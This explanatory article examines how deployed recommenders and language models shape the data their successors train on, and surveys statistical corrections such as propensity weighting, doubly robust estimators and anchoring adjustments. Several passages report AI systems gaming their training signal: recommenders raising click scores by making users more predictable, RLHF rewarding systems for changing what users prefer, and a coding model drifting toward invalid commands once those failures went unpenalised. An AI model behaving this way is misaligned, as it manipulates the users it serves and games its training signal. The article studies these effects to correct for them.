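# Separating organic human data from data shaped by earlier model deployments

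## How does a deployed model shape the data its successors learn from?

Recommender systems and language models learn from records of what people do, such as the films they rate, the links they click, the text they write and the answers they prefer. Once a company deploys such a system, people choose, rate and write in response to it, and the company trains the next model on the resulting records. Several fields have developed methods for working out which part of the data would have existed without this feedback loop. The question matters most for alignment training, in which developers use human judgements to steer a model towards what people want, because a judgement that an earlier model has shaped is weaker evidence of what people originally wanted.

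A deployed model's answer can reach its successor both as a user rating and as text on the web. For example, a tenant asks a chatbot how to reply to a rent increase, and it drafts a polite letter. She clicks the thumbs-up and later pastes two of the paragraphs into a forum thread where someone else has the same problem. The developer logs the thumbs-up and uses it to train the next version. A web crawler collects the thread, which ends up in that version's training text. Neither the rating nor the thread is necessarily labeled with where it came from.

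User feedback on a deployed model can shape its successor within hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor, a maker of programming tools, turns users' responses to its coding model Composer into training signals and ships an updated model as often as every five hours.

Organic data are data that would have been the same if the model in question had never been deployed. All other data are model-influenced. The definition depends on what caused the data, not on who wrote them, so a letter that a tenant writes herself after a year of reading a chatbot's letters may be entirely model-influenced. Data can also change over time and still be organic. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of an aging population, which changes hospital data whether or not the hospital uses a predictive model. The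 definition is hard to apply because it is counterfactual. Nobody observes the world in which the model was never deployed, so every method has to infer what that world would be like or arrange a comparison that can stand in for it.

### Five channels of influence

The chatbot can affect the tenant's data through five channels, and they differ a good deal in what it would take to undo them.

*Selection* is influence over what people were shown. The tenant rated the letter she got but never saw a blunt two-line refusal, so no record exists of how she would have rated one. Her rating may be sincere, but the model changed which ratings exist. The organic counterpart is the set of ratings she would have given if the model had not chosen what she saw. Because each rating is still genuine, reweighting alone can sometimes correct for selection, which is the idea behind propensity weighting.

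Selection also includes cases where the model's behavior removes examples from the data. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command to a tool. Jackson and colleagues report that training then pushed Composer towards invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures were never penalized. Prompts can be lost in a similar way. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the developers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned from human preferences, took prompts from people already using a previous version, so anyone who had given up on that version contributed no further prompts.

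*Anchoring* happens when seeing a score or draft changes the answer a person gives. If a rating screen shows four stars from earlier users, or a tenant edits a chatbot's draft instead of starting from a blank page, the person's answer tends to be closer to what is on the screen. The organic answer is the one the person would have given without seeing the score or draft. It is relatively easy to collect in an experiment, because the person could have given it a minute earlier.

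In *authorship*, the model wrote the text itself, as it did the two paragraphs in the forum. The organic counterpart is whatever the tenant would have posted without the model, perhaps something shorter and angrier, or nothing at all. Developers can't recover it from the pasted paragraphs. They can only find such text and then remove it or limit its share of the training data.

*Delegation* means that a person submits the model's judgement as their own. Suppose a survey company pays the tenant to compare pairs of answers, and she pastes each pair into the chatbot and submits its choice. The label comes from a human's account but contains no human judgement. Its organic counterpart is the choice she would have made by reading the two answers herself. A correction might extract her opinion from an anchored label, which still contains some of it, but not from a delegated one.

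The last channel is *preference shift*, in which using the chatbot changes what a person prefers. After a year of the chatbot's letters, the tenant has come to think of a bulleted compromise as the natural way to settle a dispute, and she rates accordingly, even with no draft in front of her and no verdict to copy. The organic counterpart is the rating she would have given if she had never used the chatbot, which nobody can observe. It is also unclear whether such a preference is well defined. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that existing alignment methods assume fixed preferences, and shows that this assumption can lead training to reward a system for influencing its users in ways they may not want.

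A single record can pass through several channels at once. The thumbs-up certainly involves selection and may also involve anchoring and preference shift. A tool that closes one channel can therefore leave the others open. For example, a perfect detector of machine-written text would catch the forum post but miss the thumbs-up.

### What influenced labels do to a reward model

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next word across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Who wrote the text matters most at this stage. Developers then usually fine-tune the model on example answers before using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks by scoring each answer. The developer then trains the language model to produce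 answers that score highly, using the reward model's scores in place of human judgments.

The usual basis for the scores is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each item has a hidden strength *p*, and the probability that a judge prefers item *i* to item *j* is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$, where *r* is the score, gives the form that reward models use:

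$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

Equal scores mean an even chance, a gap of one point means 73%, and a gap of two means 88%. The developer fits the scores by maximum likelihood, choosing those that make the recorded picks as probable as possible.

In this calculation, every label counts as a separate piece of evidence. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes the standard setup as independent draws from a single distribution, but labels that share a hidden source can bias the result. Suppose people are evenly split between a blunt style and a conciliatory one, so the true gap in scores is zero, and a fifth of the labellers delegate to a chatbot that always picks the conciliatory answer. That answer wins 60% of comparisons (half of the 80% that people judge themselves, plus the delegated 20%), and the reward model fits a gap of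 about 0.4. Collecting ten times as many labels in the same way would leave the gap at about 0.4 and make the developer more confident in it.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also list conditions for inferring from recorded picks what people would choose between any two answers, and the channels violate different ones. Consistency requires that the recorded label match the pick the person would make for that pair, which delegation violates. Positivity requires that every combination of prompt and answers have some chance of appearing, which selection can violate. Unconfoundedness requires that the pairs people see have no hidden connection with their tastes, and it fails easily when users write their own prompts. For example, if medical experts ask niche questions and like the jargon-filled answers they get, a reward model trained on their labels may score jargon as if people in general liked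 it. This can happen even if no model has influenced anyone, so purely organic labels can mislead too.

The double counting can also compound from round to round. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models one AI system and *N* − 1 users who are all trying to estimate an unknown quantity. The users take noisy measurements and partly defer to the AI, which learns from their stated beliefs. Each user treats the AI's answer as fresh evidence, although it already contains that user's earlier opinion. Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight that the AI gives to each user and $\lambda_2$ the weight that each user gives to the AI. If $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$ is greater than 1, the group's beliefs never converge on the truth, however many measurements the users take. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. I would not read the threshold as a forecast because, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge,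 people trust large crowds less than they trust a friend and also check facts elsewhere.

### Performative prediction and auto-induced distribution shift

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the loop a general mathematical form. A prediction is performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank charges more interest to an applicant it rates as risky, and the higher payments make default more likely. Ordinary machine learning assumes one fixed distribution of data. *Performative Prediction* replaces it with $D(\theta)$, the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. Retraining then means fitting the next model to the data that the current one produced. If the data distribution is not too sensitive to changes in the model, and the loss function is well behaved, repeated retraining converges to a stable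 point, where the model is the best fit to the data it produces.

A stable point need not match the organic data. In their toy example, an outcome occurs with probability $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$, where *X* is +1 or −1, the model predicts $\tfrac12 + \theta X$, and $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the model's influence. Without that influence, the correct value of $\theta$ is $\mu$, but retraining arrives at $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$. If $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.2, people with *X* = +1 have an organic rate of 70%, while the retrained model predicts 75%. The actual rate is then also 75%, because the prediction has pushed it up. The model would pass any test of accuracy on fresh data, so passing such a test doesn't show that the data are organic.

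A deployed model's prediction can make the predicted outcome more or less likely. Fybish and Susnjak contrast a forecast of death that leads doctors to withdraw treatment, which helps cause the death, with a forecast of hospital readmission that triggers follow-up care, which prevents the readmission. A correction that assumes a model's influence always makes the predicted outcome more common would make the readmission data worse.

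*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives conditions under which the two parts of the outcome can be separated. It writes the average outcome as $\alpha f^*(x) + \beta h(x)$, where $f^*$ is a signal that does not depend on the model, $h$ is the deployed model's prediction, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are their strengths. For a video site, $f^*$ might be a video's quality and $h$ its predicted watch time, which raises actual watch time because the site displays the video more prominently. When $\beta$ lies between −1 and 1, plain retraining converges to $\alpha f^*/(1-\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the scores are double $\alpha f^*$ but still in the right order. Three successive models are then enough to calculate $\beta$ and recover the signal.

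This strong result depends on strong assumptions. If $\beta$ differs between videos, even their order can be wrong. For example, a video with a signal of 0.8 and a $\beta$ of 0.5 ends up at 1.6, above one with a signal of 1 and a $\beta$ of zero. The calculation still works in that case if it is done separately for each video with unlimited data. But Hardt shows that it fails once the signal or the response to the model changes between rounds. A preference shift is such a change. If last year's recommendations changed viewers' preferences, that change becomes part of $f^*$, the term that was supposed to be free of the model's influence.

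Researchers have also studied whether training gives a system an incentive to change its users. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, use the term auto-induced distribution shift for a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour. The algorithm can change who its users are, as when inflammatory stories drive moderate readers away, or what a given user is interested in. A recommender scored on predicting clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable, and the score does not distinguish between the two. They point out that human feedback has the same weakness, since a system can win more approval by making people easier to satisfy.

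In a news service simulated by Krueger and colleagues, users' interests drifted earlier, faster and further when an extra layer of training copied the more successful recommenders and discarded the weaker ones. Because the researchers built drift into the simulation, the experiment doesn't show how much drift real services cause, but it is evidence that the choice of training method can amplify drift.

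### A system's own outputs and those of other systems

Developers have the best chance of tracing influence when the outputs are their own. Mentions of goblins in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. OpenAI also found many goblins and gremlins in the example answers it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, which mentioned the creatures more often than its predecessor did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI could search its own logs for an unusual word, but a learned tendency to favor compromise would have been much harder to spot.

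A developer's published model outputs can also re-enter its training data from outside sources. When Anthropic tested an early version of Claude Opus 4, the model sometimes referred to Jones Foods, a fictional chicken company from the firm's published experiments. Anthropic believes the cause was about 150,000 transcripts of those experiments, which had entered the pretraining data without the instructions that explained the fiction. Its main fix was to train the model on answers based on the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model that the transcripts had not affected. This removed most of the problem, but it replaced the influence of the model in the transcripts with that of Sonnet 3.7.

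A developer has no logs of what other companies' systems produce. The Chinese developer DeepSeek pretrained its V3 base model on ordinary web pages and e-books without adding synthetic data, yet *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models. Those answers would presumably have existed without DeepSeek, so they count as organic with respect to DeepSeek's own models, even though humans did not write them. Anyone who wants to recover human preferences therefore has to take "the model in question" to mean every deployed model, a standard that a developer cannot enforce using only its own records.

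Human curation that works for one model can also fail when several models train on each other's outputs. Earlier theory found that a model trained on its own outputs, after users have picked their favourites, moves steadily towards what those users prefer. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, analyse two models that also train on each other's outputs and have different users with different tastes. Raising the share of human-picked data for one model can then leave it less aligned with its own users, because the change affects the other model, whose outputs feed back into the first. Their proof that the two models converge relies on a large enough share of real data in every round. Too little real data also risks model collapse, in which repeated training on model output reduces the models' diversity and accuracy.

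## Can data be corrected for what the system chose to show?

People mostly rate films they have watched, and they mostly watch films they expect to like. A film site therefore collects few ratings of films its users would have hated, and a recommender that promotes films they will probably like makes such ratings even rarer. The absent ratings are "missing not at random", meaning that the chance of seeing a rating depends on what the rating would be. If a server fault deleted a tenth of all ratings at random, the average of the rest would still be about right. But when low ratings are more likely to be missing, the average is too high, however many ratings the site collects.

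Suppose a site has 200 films. One user would give 100 of them five stars and the other 100 one star, so her true average is 3. The recommender shows her each film she would like with probability 0.5 and each film she would dislike with probability 0.05, and she rates everything she sees. The site can expect 50 five-star ratings and 5 one-star ratings, which have a plain average of 255/55, or about 4.64.

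The site can repair this if it knows the two probabilities, or propensities. Only one disliked film in twenty gets a rating, so each one-star rating should count twenty times, and each five-star rating should count twice. The weighted total is 50 × 5 × 2 + 5 × 1 × 20 = 600, and dividing by the 200 films gives 3.0, which is the truth. This is inverse propensity scoring (IPS). For *N* items with true ratings $y_i$ and propensities $p_i$, where $o_i$ is 1 if the rating appears in the data and 0 if it does not, the estimate is

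$$\hat{\mu}_{\text{IPS}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{o_i\, y_i}{p_i}.$$

The only random quantity here is $o_i$, and its average value is $p_i$. The propensities therefore cancel:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\left[\hat{\mu}_{\text{IPS}}\right] &= \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\mathbb{E}[o_i]\, y_i}{p_i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p_i\, y_i}{p_i} \\
&= \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i .
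\end{aligned}
$$

The proof requires the true propensities, all of which must be above zero (the positivity condition). It also treats each rating $y_i$ as fixed, so weighting cannot undo a change that the recommendation itself made to a rating. The proof holds regardless of the reasons for the user's preferences. A developer can also weight a model's prediction errors this way, both to measure them and to train on them.

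### A test with known answers

To check an estimate of this kind, researchers need to know the missing ratings. In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) generated them. They took 100,000 real film ratings from MovieLens, used a standard prediction model to fill in the rest of the table for 944 users and 1,683 films, and adjusted the result to a realistic spread of stars. Then they hid about 95% of the table. Ratings of four or five stars were the most likely to stay visible, and each star below four cut that chance to a quarter, so a one-star rating was 1/64 as likely to appear as a four-star one.

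"Recommendations as Treatments" tested several deliberately flawed predictors on the visible ratings. One predictor copied the true ratings but changed some one-star ratings to five stars, and another changed an equal number of four-star ratings to five. The first is worse because each of its mistakes is off by four stars instead of one. The true average errors are 0.102 stars for the first and 0.026 for the second. Averaging over only the visible ratings gives 0.011 and 0.173, because one-star ratings are rarely visible and most of the first predictor's mistakes are therefore left out. A developer who relied on that average would choose the predictor that recommends films people hate. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) gave 0.102 and 0.026, matching the true errors.

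The average corrected by IPS is the one the site would have recorded under a different rule for choosing films, in this case a rule that shows every film with the same probability. *CALMRec* (2026), which applies such weights to a recommender's long-term memory of its users, states formally that the weights identify the evidence expected under a chosen reference policy, not a person's latent interest in any absolute sense. Equal exposure is not organic exposure either, because the user would not have watched films at random if left to herself. A site could use her unaided browsing as the reference instead, but it would need to know how she would have browsed without the recommender, which its logs do not record.

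### Wrong weights and noisy weights

The site in the example knew its propensities. Real sites often don't, especially where users do some of the choosing. If a site uses an estimate $\hat{p}_i$ in place of the true $p_i$, the formula that Schnabel and colleagues derive puts the average shortfall at

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\left(1 - \frac{p_i}{\hat{p}_i}\right).$$

If the site assumes that disliked films have a propensity of 0.1 when the truth is 0.05, the estimate averages 2.75, which is 0.25 too low. If it assumes the same propensity of 0.275 for every film (55 ratings out of 200), the estimate is the plain average of 4.64. Using no weights therefore amounts to making a bad guess about the propensities. Schnabel and colleagues conclude that estimated propensities need only be better than that guess. In their MovieLens tests, IPS always measured accuracy at least as well as the plain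 average did, even when they estimated the propensities from very little data.

Outside such tests, the quality of the estimates is hard to check. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) calls the choice of propensities a major open challenge. It reports that when the data are clicks or purchases rather than star ratings, researchers commonly assume an item's propensity follows a simple power law in how often the item appears in the data. But an item may appear often because people like it, and giving it less weight for being common then also discounts some of that preference.

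Even correct weights increase the variance of an estimate. In the 200-film example, the estimate is right on average, but its standard deviation across runs is about 0.33, because one extra one-star rating raises it by 0.1. If the recommender showed disliked films with probability 0.005 instead, each one-star rating would count 200 times and move the estimate by a whole star, and in about six runs out of ten no such rating would appear. The estimate would still be unbiased, but it would vary too much to be reliable.

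There are several ways to buy some stability back. The self-normalised version (SNIPS) divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of items:

$$\hat{\mu}_{\text{SNIPS}} = \frac{\sum_i o_i y_i / p_i}{\sum_i o_i / p_i}.$$

This removes the noise that comes from collecting more or fewer ratings than expected. If every film deserved five stars, SNIPS would return exactly 5 in any run with at least one rating, while IPS would vary around 5. SNIPS introduces a small bias. For one of the flawed predictors, it cut the standard deviation of the estimated error from 0.031 to 0.012, although Schnabel and colleagues found no such gain for a measure of ranking quality. SNIPS can also make an estimate less accurate. If the 200-film site happens to get three one-star ratings instead of five, IPS gives 2.8 and SNIPS gives 3.5.

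Clipping is a cruder method, in which the developer sets a minimum propensity so that no single rating counts too heavily. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (2026) describes it as widely used. In the example, a minimum of 0.1 reduces the standard deviation from 0.33 to 0.27, but the average estimate drops to 2.75, just as it would if the site had misestimated the propensity. The lower variance isn't worth the added bias here. Clipping might work better with propensities of 0.005, and Schnabel and colleagues' error bound suggests that overestimating small propensities can help. But clipping reduces variance by giving less weight to the items that the system tended to hide.

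Doubly robust estimators bring in a second source of information, a model that guesses every rating, seen or unseen. They start from the average guess and use the weighted data only to correct it:

$$\hat{\mu}_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat{y}_i + \frac{o_i\,(y_i - \hat{y}_i)}{\hat{p}_i}\right].$$

Suppose the model guesses 5 for the liked films, which is right, and 2 for the disliked ones, which is one star too high. The average guess is 3.5. Each of the five visible one-star ratings shows an error of −1, which is weighted by 20, so the errors total −100. Spread over 200 films, this lowers the estimate by 0.5, to 3.0. The standard deviation falls to about 0.22 because the weights now multiply small errors instead of whole ratings. The estimate is correct on average if either the guesses or the propensities are correct, which is what the name refers to. When the guesses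 are all correct, wrong propensities do no harm because the errors they weight are zero. If both are wrong, with a guess of 2 and a propensity of 0.1 for the disliked films, the estimate averages 3.25.

Neither method works well when something unrecorded affects both what people see and how much they like it. A friend's tip, for example, makes someone more likely to watch a film and to enjoy it, but the site has no record of the tip. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) simulated this with MovieLens data by setting the correlation between the unrecorded influences on seeing and on rating to 0.6. The mean squared error was 3.61 for an uncorrected model, 3.41 with IPS and 3.26 with a doubly robust estimator. A method that modelled the correlation reached 1.52, but it had an advantage because it assumed the same bell-shaped distribution that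 the researchers had used to generate the data. When the correlation was weak, IPS and the doubly robust estimator did better than the method that modelled it.

### What randomly shown items reveal

The best way to test a correction on real people is to show them randomly chosen items and see what they think. A few datasets were collected this way, and much of the research on debiasing recommenders relies on them.

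Yahoo R3 comes from a 2006 study in which Yahoo asked listeners of its LaunchCast internet radio to rate songs. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012) reports that 35,786 people contributed, all of whom had joined by clicking a link in the player. The usual test set covers 5,400 of them, who each rated ten songs drawn at random from 1,000. For Coat, a smaller dataset, Schnabel and colleagues asked 290 online workers to find the coat they most wanted to buy in a mock web shop, then to rate 24 coats they had looked at and 16 that the researchers picked at random from 300.

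The dataset in *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) is much larger and comes from a working recommender. For about two weeks, the Chinese video app Kuaishou inserted random videos into selected users' feeds without telling them. Each time the system drew up a list of videos for one of these users, there was a fixed probability that it would replace one video with a random one. The published data cover 27,285 people and 1.19 million random showings, with records of likes, viewing time and ten other signals.

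The standard procedure is to train a model on the ordinary data and test it on the random data. Schnabel and colleagues found that IPS cut the mean squared error of predicted ratings from 1.891 to 0.989 on Yahoo R3, and from 1.202 to 1.093 on Coat, a 9% reduction. The Yahoo gain was much larger, but the correction used some of the random data. To estimate the propensities, the researchers set aside 5% of the randomly collected ratings and used them to measure how common each star rating really is. For Coat, they used only facts about the workers and the coats, such as age group and colour.

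More recent comparisons find much less. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* reran more than 20 correction methods on the same underlying model, without using random data for any of them. It scored them by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a liked item above a disliked one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The third dataset, KuaiRec, also comes from Kuaishou. Nearly every user in it watched nearly every video in a fixed set.

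| Method | Coat | Yahoo R3 | KuaiRec |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.762 | 0.682 | 0.835 |
| IPS | 0.758 | 0.690 | 0.836 |
| Doubly robust (joint learning) | 0.768 | 0.696 | 0.837 |

The differences on Coat are within the variation between runs. The paper's own method, which models hidden causes, did better, with 0.775 on Coat and 0.854 on KuaiRec, but it still reduced the error by much less than half.

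How well IPS works depends a lot on what it is used for and which metric is measured. In *Towards Robust Offline Evaluation*, Khatami, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found no gain from training with IPS on Coat, where the AUC was 0.789 with it and 0.791 without. They also used the weights to evaluate a model. Its AUC was 0.791 on the random ratings and 0.751 on the self-selected ones, and IPS raised the second figure only to 0.760, less than a quarter of the way to the first. IPS did far better on precision, the share of predicted likes that were real, raising it from 0.454 on the self-selected ratings to 0.655, close to the 0.664 on the random ratings.

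Squared error rises when a model's predicted ratings are too high across the board, while AUC depends only on the order of the items, so these results suggest that weighting is good at fixing the overall level but much less good at fixing the order. *When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of KuaiRand, shows the same split with a different correction. It compares the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos in the ordinary feed and in the random insertions. People watched on average 34% of a video's length when the recommender had chosen it and 13% when it was chosen at random. The researchers then adjusted for the fact that some users watch more of everything, and took the overall level from the random data. This reduced the error in the average for each category of video, such as sport or food, by 80%. With the overall level set aside, the error in the differences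 between categories fell by 21%, and the ranking of the categories did not reliably improve.

This half of the correction is less useful for alignment training because a Bradley-Terry reward model uses only the differences between scores, not their overall level.

The largest test outside recommendation, in web search, also had discouraging results. People click on search results near the top partly because they are near the top. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, studied 1.2 billion search sessions from the Chinese search engine Baidu. They estimated the effect of position by comparing clicks on the same page when it appeared at different ranks for the same query, and the effect was large. Correcting for it made the models better at predicting clicks, but did not consistently make them better at ranking pages the way expert judges did. Experts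 and users may want different things, so this doesn't prove that the correction failed, but it gives little support to the hope that corrected click data would converge on careful human judgement.

A small amount of random data may help more than sophisticated weighting. Zhang and colleagues also used random insertions from late April to learn a separate correction for each category, froze the corrections, and applied them to the ordinary feed in early May. The average error was 0.025, against 0.053 for a single correction shared by all categories. Some newer methods are designed to use random data. *ConAlign* (2026), for instance, trains on half of the random data as well as most of the ordinary data, which makes its scores hard to compare with those of methods that train without random data.

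The random datasets are an imperfect stand-in for organic data. People browsed the Coat shop without a recommender, so Coat tests whether a method can correct for people's own choices, which would exist with or without one. Yahoo's raters were volunteers. Kuaishou drew its random videos from a filtered pool of 7,583, while the ordinary feed contained about 32 million. The people who watched them were regular users of the app, where the average user spends about 128 minutes a day, according to Gao and colleagues. Random insertion breaks the link between a person's tastes and the next video, but it doesn't remove any effect that years of earlier videos may have had on those tastes.

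### Correcting over many rounds of retraining

In the 200-film example, the system chooses only once, so there is no feedback loop. In another example, a new film site that repeatedly retrains happens to show two people a drama each. Both enjoy it, so the site shows them more dramas, and they enjoy those too. The site never collects data showing that one of them also loves horror and the other science fiction. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) uses this example to introduce a method called the causal adjustment for feedback loops (CAFL).

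Their starting point is that the loop has to pass through one narrow place. Past ratings affect the next recommendation only by way of the model that the site fitted to them. The site has that model, and can calculate from it the probability with which it recommended any item to any user. CAFL therefore weights each rating by

$$\frac{1}{P(A_{t,ui}=1 \mid \hat{\Theta}_{t-1})},$$

where $A_{t,ui}=1$ means that the site recommended item *i* to user *u* in round *t*, and $\hat{\Theta}_{t-1}$ is the model fitted in the round before. This is IPS with one large practical advantage, which is that the company doesn't have to estimate the propensities from outside. It can log them.

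Plain weighting of this sort fails on many sites because they never recommend the same item to the same person twice, so the probability is zero after the first time. CAFL fills these gaps with the rating from the round in which the item was recommended. Krauth and colleagues prove that the result is unbiased under three assumptions: recommending an item must not affect ratings of other items or ratings by other users in the same round, a person must respond to an item the same way whenever it is recommended, and every user-item pair must have had some chance of being recommended in at least one round.

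The second assumption matters most for recovering organic preferences. If people respond to an item in March as they would have in January, two months of recommendations have not changed what they want. CAFL thus corrects for selection by assuming no preference shift. Krauth and colleagues point out that the model could let tastes vary over time, but one cannot tell from a curve fitted to changing tastes whether the recommender or something else changed them.

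All the tests of CAFL were simulations, where the assumptions can hold by design. In one, 3,000 simulated users each rated 20 of 1,000 items, and CAFL had a mean squared error of 1.818, compared with 2.001 for no correction and 1.896 for the best earlier method. In two other simulated settings, CAFL beat the uncorrected recommender, but a model trained on randomly chosen items beat CAFL in most cases. CAFL was also meant to stop a recommender from pushing everyone towards the same items. It did so in one of these two settings, but in the other it made people's recommendations more alike. Random data did too, which suggests that the feedback loop had not caused the sameness there.

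### Items the system never shows

All of these methods fail when the system never shows some of the items. In the 200-film example, if the recommender never shows the disliked films, their propensity is 0 instead of 0.05, and the site collects only 50 five-star ratings. IPS then gives 2.5, because it in effect counts every hidden film as a zero, and SNIPS gives 5.0, while the true average is still 3.0. If the user would have given the hidden films three stars, the true average would be 4.0, but the data and both estimates would be the same. No formula can distinguish the two cases from these ratings, so in statistical terms the average is not identified.

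*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) shows how serious this problem can be when a developer uses old logs to choose a new system. The bias of IPS equals the reward that the new system would have earned on items the old one never showed, and neither more data nor clipping reduces it. In the paper's example, rewards run from −1 to 0, so IPS gives never-shown items the best possible score by counting them as zero. The developer is choosing between a good system with a true value of −0.1 and a bad one with a true value of −0.7. If the bad system picks never-shown items 60% of the time, the developer may choose it even with unlimited data.

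They consider three ways to build a new system despite the missing data. The developer can forbid it to use items that the old system never showed, estimate the missing rewards with a model, or allow only new systems that seldom show those items. The last worked particularly well in their experiments. It is a sensible way to build a good recommender, but it doesn't reveal what people would have thought of the hidden items. *DOLCE* (2025) makes a similar criticism of trimming, in which analysts drop the cases that lack data. Trimming makes the estimate more stable, but the estimate then describes a different population.

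A system that always shows its top choice is the extreme case, since every other choice then has a propensity of zero. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) proposes using randomness in users' behavior rather than in the system. Even if the order of a list is fixed, a user sometimes scrolls down and clicks on the ninth item, and the method calculates its weights from the probabilities of such clicks. This helps with items low on the list but not with items that were never on it.

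The direct remedy is to show a few things at random. *Counterfactual Reciprocal Recommender Systems for User-to-User Matching* (2025), a paper on services that match people with each other, notes that a large service cannot try every pair and suggests choosing a small share of what it shows at random from a preselected set of candidates. Every candidate in the set then has a known, non-zero chance of appearing, but candidates outside it still have no chance. The same problem is larger for chatbot feedback, because a chatbot can show only a tiny fraction of the answers it might have given.

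## Can influenced ratings be turned back into original opinions?

Propensity weighting corrects for which ratings a site collects, but it assumes that each rating is the user's original opinion. Suppose the site in the 200-film example starts printing a predicted score next to each film, and the scores lead the user to give two stars to films she would otherwise have given one. The site can still expect 50 five-star ratings and 5 low ones. The weighted total is now 50 × 5 × 2 + 5 × 2 × 20 = 700, and dividing by 200 gives 3.5 instead of the organic 3.0. The propensities are correct, and collecting more ratings would not help, because the weighted average accurately estimates what she would give if she rated every film with a prediction in view.

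Getting back to 3.0 requires knowing how far the predictions moved her ratings. Some researchers have measured this in experiments, and others have tried to estimate it from the ratings alone.

### How far a displayed prediction moves a rating

In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley, Lam and colleagues asked people to re-rate films. People were consistent when they saw no prediction. When they saw a prediction one point above or below their original rating, their new ratings tended to move toward it. They had watched the films some time before, though, so they may just have used the prediction to fill gaps in their memory.

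Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, ruled that out by asking people for ratings straight after they watched or read something new. In the first of three laboratory experiments, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Some saw a made-up prediction of 1.5 or 4.5 stars, which the researchers presented as a recommender's output. Those who saw the low number before the episode gave it 2.78 stars on average, and those who saw the high number gave it 3.48, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations. People who saw no number gave it 3.22.

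The second experiment used a working recommender. Each of 197 people watched a show they had not seen before, and the researchers displayed the real prediction, the prediction plus or minus 1.5 stars, or nothing. In the third, 61 people each rated 40 jokes with predictions that the researchers had left alone or changed by up to 1.5 stars. All three experiments allow a comparison between numbers three stars apart:

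| Experiment | Gap between high and low numbers | Gap between the resulting ratings | Shift per star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitcom, made-up predictions | 3 stars | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| TV shows, altered predictions | 3 stars | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Jokes, altered predictions | 3 stars | 1.06 | 0.35 |

A later review by the same group, *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (2022), gives a typical shift of about 0.35 stars, though the shift in the television experiments was roughly half to two-thirds of that. The one-star lift in the 200-film example is therefore larger than typical. For jokes, a prediction 1.5 stars too high raised ratings by half a star. With that lift, the weighted estimate in the film example would be 3.25.

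Whether an original opinion remains to be recovered depends on whether the displayed rating changes people's enjoyment or only the answer they give. In the sitcom experiment, the rating had about the same effect when people first saw it after the episode, too late to change how much they enjoyed watching. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that it probably acts while people are deciding on an answer. If so, their enjoyment is unaffected, and a correction could try to recover it. But the effect extends beyond the ratings people give. In other experiments the review describes, people named their own price for songs, and adding one star to the displayed rating raised what they would pay by almost 20%, even when they had to listen to a sample first.

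People also seem to treat the number a recommender shows them as information. When the researchers described the recommender as an early test version, the gap between the high and low groups in the sitcom experiment fell from 0.70 to 0.25 stars and was no longer statistically significant. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, the journal version of the research, concludes that the effect is not purely numerical. A correction measured on one site may therefore not work on a site that people trust more.

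### Subtracting the shift

A site usually knows which prediction it displayed, so it could try to subtract the effect. In the simplest model, a rating *r* is a weighted average of the person's own opinion *o* and the displayed prediction *s*, with weight *k* on the prediction. Solving for the opinion gives

$$o = \frac{r - ks}{1-k}.$$

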